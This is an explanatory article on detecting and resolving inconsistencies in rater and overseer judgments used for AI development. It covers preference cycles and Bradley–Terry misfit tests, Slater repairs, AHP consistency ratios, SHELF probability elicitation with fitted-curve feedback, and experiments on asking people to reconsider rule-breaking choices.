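Newman's remedy is to assume in advance that an option's chance of beating an average one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This has the same effect as giving each option one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. If a rater chose A over B, B over C and A over C once each, the fitted chances become 71 percent for both A over B and B over C, and 86 percent for A over C. These percentages depend heavily on the assumption, so a developer should not present them to the rater as a measure of how firm their preferences are.

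### Telling noise from a cycle

The gaps in the table could be due to luck. We can test this by squaring each pair's gap as a proportion (0.23 here), multiplying by the number of comparisons, and dividing by p(1−p), where p is the fitted chance. The results are 2.2, 2.2 and 2.3, which add up to a misfit statistic of about 6.7.

Singh and Davidov give the degrees of freedom for such tests as (pairs compared) − (items − 1), which here is 3 − 2 = 1. Only differences between scores matter, so the model needs two numbers to describe three answers, and one of the three observed proportions is left free to disagree with it. With one degree of freedom, a statistic of 6.7 or more would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time if the model were right. That percentage is approximate with ten comparisons per pair, and Singh and Davidov regard better tests for win-or-lose data as an open problem.

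If an overseer chooses C over A in 6 of 10 comparisons, that alone is weak evidence that they prefer C. An overseer with no preference would have a 38 percent chance of picking C at least 6 times. If the overseer kept choosing C 60 percent of the time, it would take about 70 comparisons to show convincingly that they favor it.

Together, the three results are evidence against a single score per answer. Suppose the overseer's true chance of picking A over B is 80 percent, and the same for B over C. The odds are then 4 to 1 for each pair. In the Bradley–Terry model these odds multiply, so the odds of picking A over C should be 16 to 1, or 94 percent. The overseer picked A over C 40 percent of the time, which is far lower than the model predicts, even if the two 80 percent figures are partly luck.

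The evidence of misfit can be just as strong without a cycle. Suppose the overseer judges each pair 20 times and picks A over B 16 times, B over C 16 times and A over C 12 times. The majorities are transitive, yet the misfit statistic is 7.2, higher than before. Singh and Davidov make the more general point that a circular component in the data produces a cycle only when it outweighs the component that a ranking can explain.

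The misfit could also come from the particular curve that the Bradley–Terry model uses to turn scores into probabilities. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses a test that does not depend on that curve. Under any model that gives each option one score and adds the same kind of independent random error to each, someone who usually picks A over B and B over C must pick A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. In the example, A should beat C at least 80 percent of the time. The closest set of probabilities that obeys this weaker rule puts all three at two thirds, which lowers the misfit statistic to 4.8. A value at least that high would occur by chance roughly 3 percent of the time, so there is still evidence against a single score, but it is weaker.

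The same paper applied this kind of test to seven language models that repeatedly compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every case, noise around a single ordering could not explain the choices, even when the wording of the question and the order of the options were fixed. For example, when asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored hitting the old woman over the athlete.

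Developers who use AI judges in place of raters therefore can't assume that averaging over more samples will remove the cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* reports that cycle rates for AI judges of long answers range from 4.7 percent for GPT-4o to 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5. Estimating how much of this is noise requires repeated judgments, not just these rates.

The same limit applies to human raters. Singh and Davidov note that when nobody has judged any pair more than once, testing for misfit requires extra information about either the amount of noise or which items are likely to be involved. Repeating questions can provide the information about noise.

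### Why a three-way cycle cannot identify the mistake

If the rater made each choice in a cycle once, changing any one of them removes the cycle, so a developer can't tell from the cycle alone which choice to ask the rater about.

| Choice reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

Among three answers, a single mistaken choice creates a cycle only if it is between the best and worst answers. This doesn't identify the mistake, because each of the three choices is between the best and worst answers in one of the three rankings consistent with a single mistake. If all comparisons are equally error-prone and the developer has no other information about the answers, each choice is equally likely to be the mistake.

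Repeated choices give only limited help in deciding which pair to query. In the example, the gap between observed and fitted choices is 2.3 for all three pairs, so looking for the largest gap does not single one out. The gaps are equal because the fitted scores reproduce each answer's total wins. If A does better than expected against B, it must do equally worse than expected against C. Dividing by p(1−p) makes the gap between A and C slightly larger than the others (2.3 against 2.2), but only because the fitted chance for that pair is further from 50 percent. A program that flagged the largest value would therefore be choosing on almost no evidence.

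Adding a fourth answer can show which of the three original comparisons conflicts most with the rest, but an answer that loses to A, B and C, like D in the first example, adds nothing. Suppose instead that D falls between A and C. The overseer picks A over D in 8 comparisons out of 10 and D over C in 8 out of 10, and splits evenly between B and D. Fitting the model to all six pairs gives a gap of 3.4 choices for A and C, twice the 1.7 for each of the four pairs that link A or C to B or D. The comparison of A with C now stands out because two separate chains, one through B and one through D, contradict it.

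### Finding the fewest reversals

Another approach is to find the smallest number of choices that must be reversed to remove all the cycles. *On the Boolean dimension of a graph and other related parameters* (2021) traces this number, the Slater index, to a 1961 paper. *Parameterizing edge modification problems above lower bounds* (2015) explains that deleting choices instead of reversing them gives the same minimum when the rater has compared every pair. Removing the three-way cycles is also enough, because a complete set of choices without three-way cycles has no cycles at all.

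Among the dog's choices, reversing apple over meat removes four of the five cycles. The last cycle is biscuit over pear, pear over cheese and cheese over biscuit, and reversing any one of those choices removes it. The minimum is therefore two reversals, and three different pairs achieve it. Because ties like this can occur, niplav, a writer on the forum LessWrong who studies how to make inconsistent preferences consistent, has the method return every smallest set of reversals instead of just one.

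Comparing the smallest repairs also shows whether their disagreements affect the top choice. All three put meat first, chocolate second and apple last, and differ only in how they order biscuit, pear and cheese. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) defines a Slater winner as an option that comes first in at least one smallest repair, so meat is the only Slater winner here. A developer who needs only a rater's favorite answer could ignore a cycle like the one among biscuit, pear and cheese. But when the three answers in a cycle are the only options, all of them are Slater winners, and picking one without asking the rater would be arbitrary.

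Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of items grows. This hardly matters for one rater and one prompt, because a computer can try every possible ranking. Four answers have 24 rankings, six have 720, and ten have about 3.6 million.

With repeated choices, the program can count individual judgments instead of majorities. In the 30 comparisons of A, B and C, the ranking A, B, C contradicts 10 judgments, while B, C, A and C, A, B each contradict 14. This suggests querying the choice of C over A, which has the narrowest majority. In the dog's case, by contrast, apple over meat was suspect because of how many other choices it contradicted.

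Neither reason proves that a choice is wrong. A rater might have one unusual preference that they would defend, or might have made two mistakes that happen to agree. It is therefore safer to show the rater the whole cycle without highlighting the suspect choice.

Sometimes the incoherence comes from one item rather than one pair. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, DeepSeek-R1 14B's comparisons of city populations fitted a mixture of orderings. Denver ranked third out of 50 cities in two of them and 41st in the most common one. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8 percent broke the rule about how often the best option should win, compared with 5.7 percent overall. If an overseer showed a pattern like this, asking what they believe about Denver would be more useful than asking about a dozen comparisons.

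Such patterns may not last, however. Singh and Davidov found misfit in all nine seasons of professional basketball results they analyzed, but the teams responsible kept changing. A team involved in cycles one season had about a 51 percent chance of being involved the next, compared with 39 percent for other teams. A rater's preferences may change less than basketball teams do between seasons, but the result is a reason to check whether a flagged item still produces misfit in new comparisons.

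Some developers already search preference data for contradictions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process that uses a Bradley–Terry model to find cycles and near ties before they dominate training. If a group of labels conflicts with a reward model checked against human-verified data, the process corrects those labels or gives them less weight. It doesn't consult the people who made the original choices, so their recorded preferences may change without their knowledge.

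### The consistency ratio

Some methods ask how many times better one option is than another. The best known is the analytic hierarchy process, a decision method Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, which uses a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues, in *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, state that such judgments are fully consistent when the ratio of A to C equals the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C. For example, if A is 2 times as good as B and B is 3 times as good as C, A must be 6 times as good as C.

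This is much stricter than transitivity. Suppose the overseer says that A is only 2 times as good as C. The ranking is still A, B, C, with no cycle, but the ratios are inconsistent. The consistency ratio measures how inconsistent they are. It is calculated from the largest eigenvalue of the table of ratios, which equals n when the judgments about n options are perfectly consistent and rises as they conflict more.

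1. Find the eigenvalue. In this case it is 3.136.
2. Subtract n and divide by n − 1 to get the consistency index, which is 0.136/2 = 0.068.
3. Divide by the random index, the average consistency index of randomly generated judgments. Ishizaka and Antoniades, in *Are inconsistent decision better*, list Saaty's value for three options as 0.58. The consistency ratio is 0.068/0.58 = 0.12.

The usual rule is that the ratio should not exceed 0.10, so this overseer would have to reconsider. If they had said that A was 3 times as good as C, the ratio would have been 0.05 and they would have passed, even though their other answers imply that A is 6 times as good.

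Ishizaka and Antoniades report the criticism that the 10 percent limit is arbitrary, which is understandable because the random index varies between versions of the method. *Specific Characteristics of Applying the Paired Comparison Method* (Saiko, 2009) uses a formula that gives a random index of 0.66 for three options, so a consistency index of 0.062 passes with that value but fails with Saaty's.

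A more serious problem is that a set of judgments can pass the check while containing a cycle. Suppose an overseer judges that A is twice as good as B, B is twice as good as C, and C is twice as good as A. The overseer also judges each of these three answers to be 9 times as good as D and 9 times as good as E, and D to be twice as good as E. The consistency ratio is 0.08, which is below the limit, because the many judgments about D and E are consistent enough to offset the cycle's effect on the ratio. The check would therefore approve this overseer, who has no coherent favorite, but reject the one above, whose ranking is clear. Iida proposes reducing the ratios to wins and losses and applying Kendall and Babington Smith's test, which would reveal the cycle. A developer who needs only a ranking should rely on that test more than on the consistency ratio.

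The consistency ratio is no better at finding a mistake among three judgments. The best-fitting weights for the overseer who gave 2, 3 and 2 miss all three ratios by the same factor, 1.44. *Axiomatizations of inconsistency indices for triads* (2018) notes that almost all such measures are functions of one another when there are only three options, so a different measure would not help much either.

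With more options, the errors differ between comparisons. Ishizaka and Antoniades describe software that shows a person their most inconsistent comparison so they can change it. If they keep it, the software shows the next most inconsistent one. It recalculates after each change and stops when the consistency ratio falls below 0.10 or the person has considered every comparison. Software can also make the corrections itself, though Cavallo and colleagues note that most of the 18 students in an experiment by Linares felt that these corrections did not represent their preferences better.

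### Checking while the expert is still answering

All of these methods are applied after the judgments have been collected. Saiko instead wrote a program that checks for contradictions after each judgment, partly to catch typing errors that an expert would correct at once. In trials with 20 to 30 items, Saiko found that reversing a single judgment could change one of the final weights by 30 percent while changing the consistency index by only 7 percent.

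The expert compares the first item with all the others, then the second item with all those after it, and so on. For each pair, they say whether the two are equally important, one is more important, or one is much more important. From the second item onward, each new judgment completes the comparisons among at least one set of three items. The program checks each completed set against a list of 14 kinds of conflict and prompts the expert to correct any it finds.

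The program's weak point is how it decides where the mistake is. While the expert works through the second item's comparisons, the program treats any of the three judgments in a triple as a possible error. From the third item on, it assumes that only the newest judgment can be wrong.

Suppose an expert's settled ranking is A, B, C, D, but they mistakenly record D over B. This creates no conflict yet, because A beats both. The last question compares C with D. The expert correctly picks C, but this completes a cycle of B over C, C over D and D over B, and the program asks them to correct the choice of C over D. If they comply, the result is a consistent ranking of A, D, B, C, with their least favorite item in second place. Showing all three choices and letting the expert change any of them would avoid this, though the interruption would be slightly longer.

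In Saiko's trial, three experts each made the 378 judgments needed to compare 28 items, both with and without the check. With the check, their weights agreed more closely and their consistency ratios were between 0.02 and 0.05. But low ratios are almost guaranteed when a program challenges each contradiction as it appears, and three experts are too few to show much about agreement. Saiko did not compare the weights with any outside standard, so the experts may have become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

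## Showing people the probability distribution fitted to their estimates

Some overseers give numbers instead of choices. For example, a developer preparing to release an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by using software) may ask a specialist how many unsafe actions to expect in 1,000 runs. The specialist gives a few estimates, and a program fits a probability distribution to them. That distribution implies many things the specialist never stated, including the chance of a very bad result.

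The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is one of the leading methods for getting such estimates. The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it at the University of Sheffield. In one step, people see what their estimates imply and can change their answers.

### From three estimates to a curve

In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan describes the sequence, which a facilitator leads.

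1. The expert gives a plausible range. The facilitator asks them to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside it. If they would believe the report, the range is too narrow.
2. The expert gives a median, the value that the quantity is equally likely to be above or below.
3. The expert gives two quartiles, which together with the median divide the possible values into four equally likely parts.
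4. The program fits a curve, and the facilitator points out what it implies.
5. The expert accepts the curve, changes an answer or asks for a different curve.

When several experts take part, they answer privately, discuss their reasons, and then agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after listening to them. The last two steps matter most for the group's answers, because the final curve represents those answers.

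SHELF asks about the middle of the distribution because people judge its extremes poorly. O'Hagan asked people on a training course how long a drive to Heathrow Airport might take. Some first gave a time they were 95 percent confident the drive would not exceed, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes, so a stated 95 percent bound may mean little more than "very likely". But when an expert describes only the middle, the fitted curve determines the extremes, so the expert has to see them to judge whether they are acceptable.

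For each type of probability curve, the program adjusts the curve to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities the expert stated and those the curve gives. *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework* (Oakley, 2024) documents software that does this for about ten types of curve, plots the results, and reports fitted probabilities and percentiles.

By default, Oakley's feedback function reports fitted values only at the points the expert has already judged. These show how well the curve matches the expert's answers, but not what else it implies. To see more, the facilitator has to request other values, such as the 95th percentile or the chance of exceeding a particular number.

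MATCH's *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool* puts the same method on a web page. People can type in quartiles, drag the borders between colored areas, or stack chips in bins to show which values are more likely, and then open a window called "Fitting & Feedback". *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), guidance from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, recommends that at this point the expert look at the 5th and 95th percentiles and consider why the true value is unlikely to be that small or that large. This takes more thought than deciding whether a curve looks right.

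### An overseer's estimate of unsafe actions

Suppose an overseer gives a median of 20 unsafe actions in 1,000 runs, with quartiles of 15 and 25. In a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, the quartiles lie 0.674 standard deviations from the middle, so the standard deviation is 5/0.674, or about 7.4. The 5th and 95th percentiles are 1.645 standard deviations from the middle, at about 8 and 32. The chance of more than 40 unsafe actions, which is 2.7 standard deviations above the middle, is about 0.35 percent.

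Other curves fit the same answers. The Student-t distribution is also symmetrical but makes extreme values more likely. The lognormal distribution has a longer tail on the right and cannot go below zero.

| Curve | Fitted quartiles and median | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Chance of more than 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15, 20, 25 | 7.8 | 32.2 | 0.35% |
| Student-t (3 degrees of freedom) | 15, 20, 25 | 4.6 | 35.4 | 2.8% |
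| Lognormal | 15.2, 19.6, 25.4 | 10.5 | 36.8 | 3.1% |

The chance of more than 40 unsafe actions is about nine times higher with the lognormal curve than with the normal one, although both closely match the overseer's three answers. The program can't identify a single best curve by fit alone, because the normal and Student-t curves both match the answers exactly. A developer who cares mainly about bad outcomes would be relying more on the choice of curve than on the overseer's answers.

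Suppose the overseer objects that the normal curve's 0.35 percent chance of more than 40 unsafe actions is too low, because a similar agent did much worse last year. They would put it at 5 percent. The overseer's judgments are still coherent. They imply a 25 percent chance of fewer than 15 unsafe actions, 25 percent for 15 to 20, 25 percent for 20 to 25, 20 percent for 25 to 40, and 5 percent for more than 40. These add up to 100 percent and none is negative, so a distribution with a longer right tail can satisfy them all. The problem is misfit, and the remedy is a different curve. If the facilitator instead persuaded the overseer to lower the 5 percent, the record would contain the software's assumption in place of the overseer's belief.

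An overseer might give a 5 percent chance of more than 40 unsafe actions and a 3 percent chance of more than 30. No distribution can fit both estimates, because any result above 40 is also above 30, so at least one number has to change. A program can find this error before fitting a distribution by checking that the chance of exceeding a threshold never rises as the threshold does. MATCH tells users that their probabilities must be coherent in this way. For instance, in the mode that starts with a median, a range entirely above or below the median cannot have a probability of more than 0.5.

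Careless questions can also produce a bad curve. To avoid confusing experts, Dstl suggests asking for the most likely value and treating the answer as the median. The two are the same for a symmetrical curve but not for a skewed one. An overseer whose beliefs match the lognormal curve in the table would say 17 is the most likely number, and the program would use that as the median, although the overseer's median is nearly 20.

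Scores are another way to show the fitted distribution. *A blueprint of ELI* (Van Lenthe, 1993) describes a program that shows people scores from a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to someone who reports their true beliefs. Under one common rule, the overseer with the normal curve would gain about 70 points if the count turned out to be 20 and lose 35 if it were 40. The worst possible loss is 38. An overseer who thinks 40 shouldn't score almost as badly as 400 can tell that the tail is too thin without thinking about percentiles.

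### Experts who rejected the first curve

Jurek, Baltazar and colleagues (2021), in *Response (minimum clinically relevant change) in ASD symptoms after an intervention*, describe in detail a SHELF session run by O'Hagan and Oakley. Five autism specialists estimated how many points a patient's score on an autism rating scale must improve before clinicians would see a benefit, on average. The group agreed on three probabilities, and the program fitted a curve to them with an upper limit of 5 points.

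The experts rejected the fitted curve. They thought that it gave too much probability to values below 1 and between 4.75 and 5, and that 5 should not be a hard limit. Oakley showed them how the curve would change with different limits and probabilities, and they settled on new ones.

| Judgment | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Upper plausible limit | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of 3.5 points or less | 0.33 | 0.20 |
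| Chance of 4 points or less | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Chance of more than 4.75 points | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The choice of curve only partly explains the first result. The experts had put a probability of 0.20 on the last quarter of a point below their own upper limit, and 0.35 on the three quarters of a point before that. Any curve that fitted those answers would have been densest near the limit. The feedback therefore showed the experts a consequence of their own judgments that they had not noticed and did not believe.

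The revision also raised the group's probability of a value between 3.5 and 4.75 from 0.47 to 0.65, even though the plausible range now extended further upward. This greater confidence may be an improvement, but it is a reason for caution because experts' ranges are often too narrow to begin with. Nobody can check the result against a measured value. The experts were also choosing among curves on a screen, so their final probabilities may partly reflect which picture they liked.

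People can also accept a curve they know to be imperfect. O'Hagan describes a session about how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over in the UK would change by 2035. The experts rejected a Student-t curve because it was symmetrical and their judgments were not. They chose a lognormal curve instead. The facilitator told them that it ruled out any fall of more than 2 percent, but they decided that such a fall was too unlikely to matter. A developer could likewise tell the overseer exactly where the curve departs from their view and record whether they accept the curve anyway.

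Some people don't notice when the fitted distribution fails to match their beliefs. In *Expert Elicitation for Latent Growth Curve Models*, a study of post-traumatic stress in children with burns, three experts adjusted their distributions after seeing them plotted. Another expert mentioned having "a lot of uncertainty anyway" but kept a distribution whose 99 percent range for the children's starting level of symptoms was only 27.2 to 41.7.

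### Showing the data that a belief predicts

Some beliefs are about quantities nobody observes directly, such as the parameters of a statistical model. Suppose a model predicts an exam score by multiplying attendance by one number and study time by another, then adding the results. Attendance and study time run from 0 to 100. Someone who expects a perfect student to score about 100 might set each multiplier at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

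Those settings predict unrealistic scores, even though they sound reasonable. For a student with 100 on both measures, the predicted score averages 100, with a standard deviation of 28. Half of such students would score above 100, which is impossible, and about one in six above 128. Statisticians call a person's distribution for the multipliers a prior, because it describes their beliefs before they see any data. In a prior predictive check, the person is shown data simulated from their prior.

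A program can also work in the other direction. In the method from *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (Hartmann, Agiashvili et al., 2020), people estimate how likely various observable outcomes are, and the program searches for the prior that best predicts their answers. It also measures how well the model can reproduce their probabilities, which can show them that the model does not suit their beliefs.

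Hartmann and colleagues tried this with five computer science doctoral students and a model of human growth. The students gave probabilities for the heights of boys at four ages, and also estimated the model's parameters directly. The researchers compared both sets of results with values from real growth data. One parameter was a height partway through growth, for which the reference value was 162.9 cm. One student's probabilities implied 162.8 cm, while the same student's direct estimate was 129.1 cm. All five students felt more comfortable judging heights than parameters.

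Comfort did not guarantee accuracy, though. According to the supplement to *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, a second student's answers about heights implied an average adult height of 191.7 cm, with a standard deviation of only about 2 cm. The reference value was 174.6 cm, about eight standard deviations away. Direct questions gave a much better estimate of 172.7 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Showing this student the implied average might have helped, because most people would recognize 191.7 cm as far too tall for an average man.

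*PriorWeaver* (Xiao, Oulasvirta and colleagues, 2025) found that people need to know how to fix a bad prediction as well as see it. Seventeen people who knew statistics but had never done a Bayesian analysis each used two tools. In one, they specified distributions for the model's parameters. In the other, PriorWeaver, they built imaginary cases, such as a student who studies hard and scores well, and the program derived the prior from those cases. Both tools showed prior predictive checks.

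With the first tool, ten of the 17 resorted to trial and error. One saw that the predictions still included impossible scores above 100 but could not work out which parameter to change. With PriorWeaver, people who saw impossible predictions could remove unrealistic cases or add better ones. They rated their final priors as closer to what they knew. Because both tools gave feedback, the study can't show whether feedback helps. It also relied on ratings and the plausibility of the predictions, and did not compare them with real outcomes. The study does suggest that feedback should use the same terms as the questions. For example, an overseer who estimated numbers of unsafe actions should see numbers of unsafe actions rather than a standard deviation.

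### Showing what hypothetical results would imply

A prior also determines how far someone should change their mind when evidence arrives. In *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments*, Ouyang, Eng and colleagues (2024) use this property, which they call prior–posterior coherence, to test whether a fitted prior matches a person's beliefs. If an expert would reject the conclusion that follows from the fitted prior and some new data, either the prior does not describe what they believed or they are not combining it with the data coherently.

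The researchers asked ten clinicians how much the distance stroke patients can walk in six minutes would change over a year of usual care. The clinicians gave one estimate with no data and 15 more for hypothetical results, such as an average gain of 10 meters among 30 patients. They gave best guesses, not probabilities. A program then found the normal prior that came closest to producing all 16 answers.

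With a normal prior, the estimate after seeing data is a weighted average of the initial opinion and the result. Suppose a clinician expects no change, then changes the estimate to +5 meters after seeing a gain of 10 meters among ten patients. The clinician has moved halfway, so the initial opinion carries as much weight as ten patients. If 30 patients showed the same gain, the opinion would have a quarter of the total weight and the estimate should be +7.5 meters. With 100 patients, it should be about +9 meters.

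Each clinician received a table and a plot comparing their answers with the fitted ones, an explanation of the worst mismatches, and an invitation to revise their answers. All seven who revised became more coherent. The typical gap between their answers and the fitted ones fell from an average of 7.4 meters to 2.8. Of the five with initial gaps of about 6 meters or more, four ended below 4 meters. Most of their priors changed only modestly, but one clinician, who had apparently misunderstood the task, went from expecting a gain of 0.9 meters to expecting a loss of 26.7.

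These results show that feedback can make answers fit together, but the study had no comparison group. The feedback included a simple rule for choosing consistent answers and listed the fitted value for every question, so a clinician could improve by following instructions. The display also changed between rounds. Each question stood alone in the first round, but in the second the clinicians saw all their answers in one table, which several said was helpful. Some clinicians felt pressured to revise their answers.

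The most coherent clinician shows why a small gap is not enough. After revision, this clinician's answers were perfectly coherent, but the prior fitted to them had a mean and standard deviation of zero. No evidence could shift that prior, so in effect the clinician would still expect no change after seeing 100 patients improve by an average of 30 meters.

The rule in the feedback also depends on the shape of the prior. Clinicians were told to keep each estimate between their initial opinion and the new result. Suppose a clinician thinks the change will be either +20 or −20 meters, with equal probability, depending on whether hospitals have recovered from the pandemic. Their initial average is zero. If a study with a standard error of 10 meters found a gain of 10, that result would be about 55 times as likely if the true change were +20 as if it were −20. The clinician should now expect a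 change of about +19 meters, which is outside the permitted range of 0 to 10. The rule would classify this answer as inconsistent, even though the clinician disagrees only with the assumption that the prior is a normal curve.

### Whether the feedback makes judgments better

The support for this practice comes mainly from the experience of people who run elicitations. None of the studies above randomly assigned people to see or not see a fitted curve and then scored both groups' estimates against the truth. O'Hagan acknowledges that nobody can say which of the leading elicitation methods is most accurate, and that the methods reflect their developers' judgment as well as the evidence. Experiments would need many real experts and questions whose answers later became known. Piccolotto (2025), in *Towards Visualization Supported Uncertainty Elicitation*, finds that researchers in visual analytics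 have no established good practices for designing or evaluating such displays.

The nearest controlled evidence comes from two experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004). People who had to produce a range for an unknown quantity were overconfident, but the overconfidence almost disappeared when people instead judged the probability that the same ranges contained the answer. This is encouraging for SHELF, because feedback moves the overseer from producing a range to judging one. The overseer who gave quartiles of 15 and 25 now has to judge a range of 8 to 32.

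But the usual display tells the overseer that this range has a 90 percent probability without first asking how likely they think it is. O'Hagan's own experiments show how easily a number can influence people. About 180 course participants estimated the chances that a census figure exceeded 2 million and 8 million. Those who considered 8 million first gave higher probabilities for both, on average. A facilitator could reduce this risk by showing the range of 8 to 32, asking how likely the count is to fall within it, and only then revealing the 90 percent figure. That would also make the experimental result more relevant, though nobody has tested this procedure as part of SHELF.

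Asking for a whole distribution from the start may help too. In three experiments in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, people were less overconfident when they had to assign a probability to every part of the possible range. Hu and Simmons (2023) later reexamined whether stating a full distribution has this effect. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) controlled what information each person saw, so the researchers knew the correct answers. They found that ordinary people's sense of a distribution can be highly accurate, depending on how the researcher asks for it. These studies are more direct evidence for improving the questions people are asked than for giving them feedback on their estimates.

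*The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* warns that group feedback may also lead experts with extreme views to move toward the majority when they see everyone's answers. The group then looks more coherent, even if the outlier was right. Showing each overseer only their own curve before any discussion would at least preserve a record of their original view.

Researchers can test the feedback step properly. *Supplementary material 2*, a plan for elicitation experiments in health care, has participants learn about a quantity only from simulated data, so the researchers can calculate the distribution each person should hold and measure how far their answers are from it. A similar experiment could show overseers a sample of agent runs and ask for a median and quartiles. One group would then see the fitted curve, a second would reconsider their answers without seeing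 it, and a third would do neither. The second group is needed because reconsidering might improve answers even without the curve.

Developers could also test feedback on real forecasts. A developer can run an agent 1,000 times and count the unsafe actions, whereas O'Hagan's experts may wait until 2035 to learn how accurate they were. Over a few dozen forecasts of these counts, about half of the counts should fall between the overseers' quartiles and about one in 20 should exceed the fitted 95th percentile. The feedback is worth the time it takes if the revised curves come closer to those rates than the original ones, without simply becoming wider.

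## Asking people to reconsider choices that break a rule they accept

Researchers have tested feedback on choices more strictly than feedback on probability curves. Since the 1960s, they have shown people where their own choices break a rule such as transitivity, and recorded whether they change the choices, reject the rule or do neither. These experiments use gambles and investments, not AI outputs, but they are the best available guide to what raters might do when shown a cycle in their own choices.

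### What the wording does

Suppose a rater has preferred answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a program shows them all three choices. If the screen reads "Please correct the inconsistent answer", the rater learns that the developer considers one choice an error, and may reverse a choice just to finish the task. If the screen includes an argument for transitivity, such as that someone with cyclic preferences can't name a favorite, a rater who changes a choice may agree with the argument or may simply trust whoever wrote it.

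A neutral screen shows the choices and the rule they break, and lets the rater change any choice, reject the rule, do both, or do neither. If the rater accepted the rule before learning that their choices broke it, a changed choice is reasonable evidence that they consider the original a mistake.

The program could also leave out the rule and let people look at their choices again. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes an experiment by Breig and Feldman that did this with 25 risky choices. The average score on an index of consistency rose from 0.676 to 0.761, where 1 is perfect, so a second look alone helps a little. Nielsen and Rehbeck object that when people don't know what the conflict is, a researcher can't tell whether they would stand by the first answer or the second.

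### An experiment with a neutral screen

Nielsen and Rehbeck's own experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and three stages.

1. Participants read 18 rules, illustrated with colored circles that stood for unknown gambles. For each rule, they decided whether the experimenters should apply it for them or whether they would rather make the choice themselves. If someone accepted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters would record A over C without asking.
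2. They made 33 choices between gambles. The researchers took these from earlier studies in which people had often broken the rules.
3. They saw every conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made, with a note of what the rule would have required. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

A random draw from the original and revised decisions determined each person's payment, so careless answers could cost money.

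Six of the 18 rules were standard axioms of choice, six were reversed versions of those axioms, and six were meaningless fillers. Under the reversed version of transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. The reversed rules served as controls, because people who accept whatever an experimenter shows them, or who want to avoid making choices, should accept a reversed rule about as readily as a standard one. Participants accepted the standard rules about 85 percent of the time and the reversed ones about 10 percent.

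Accepting a rule did not help people follow it. They broke rules they had accepted in 30 percent of the tests and rules they had not accepted in 24 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The table shows what people did when their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted. "Other" covers people who changed both the rule and the choices, or whose new choices still broke the rule.

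| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices | Dropped rule | Left conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Consistency: make the same choice every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an option you didn't choose changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Branch independence: swapping an outcome that both options share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 5% |
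| Independence: mixing both options with the same third gamble changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Dominance: take the gamble with the better chance of reaching every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| All six reversed | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

Overall, people changed their choices in 47 percent of conflicts, dropped the rule in 13 percent, and left the conflict unresolved in just over a third. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by people's own standards. But the 47 percent figure depends on the mix of questions. Dominance produced 194 of the 468 conflicts, and people changed their choices less often for dominance than for any other rule. Giving each rule equal weight would raise the figure to 57 percent.

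The results for transitivity are among the clearest. In the first stage, 83 percent of participants accepted transitivity and 11 percent accepted its reverse. Of those who accepted transitivity, 43 percent later broke it at least once. They then changed their choices in 27 of the 41 conflicts and dropped the rule in only two. In the 22 conflicts with the reversed rule, nobody changed their choices to create the cycle it required, and in half of them participants dropped the rule. So participants who changed their choices to fit transitivity were not just obeying whatever rule they were shown. But with only 41 conflicts, sampling error alone is compatible with a true rate of changed choices anywhere from about 51 to 78 percent.

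When people saw that they had answered the same question differently, they settled on one answer 79 percent of the time and never dropped the consistency rule.

The conflicts that people left unresolved are harder to interpret. Someone may accept a rule in general but want an exception, may not understand the conflict, or may be tired. Participants faced six conflicts on average and as many as 22. They left 31 percent of the first conflicts they saw for each rule unresolved and 40 percent of the last. That rise could be due to chance. But in another version of the experiment, people had to pay $1 to make their own choice, so they accepted more rules and faced more conflicts. In that version, the unresolved share rose from 33 to 65 percent, so at least some unresolved conflicts seem to be due to fatigue.

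### When people follow any rule at all

Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested 500 people online, using only independence and its absurd reverse. They simplified the last stage, asking people only whether to keep the rule and whether to keep their original choices or switch to the ones the rule required. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31 percent of conflicts, the same rate as for its reverse.

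Counting revisions can therefore mislead developers. A developer who ran only the first half of the experiment would see nearly a third of people revise their choices and might conclude that they had recognized their errors. The results for the reversed rule show that people may revise just as often to follow a rule that makes no sense.

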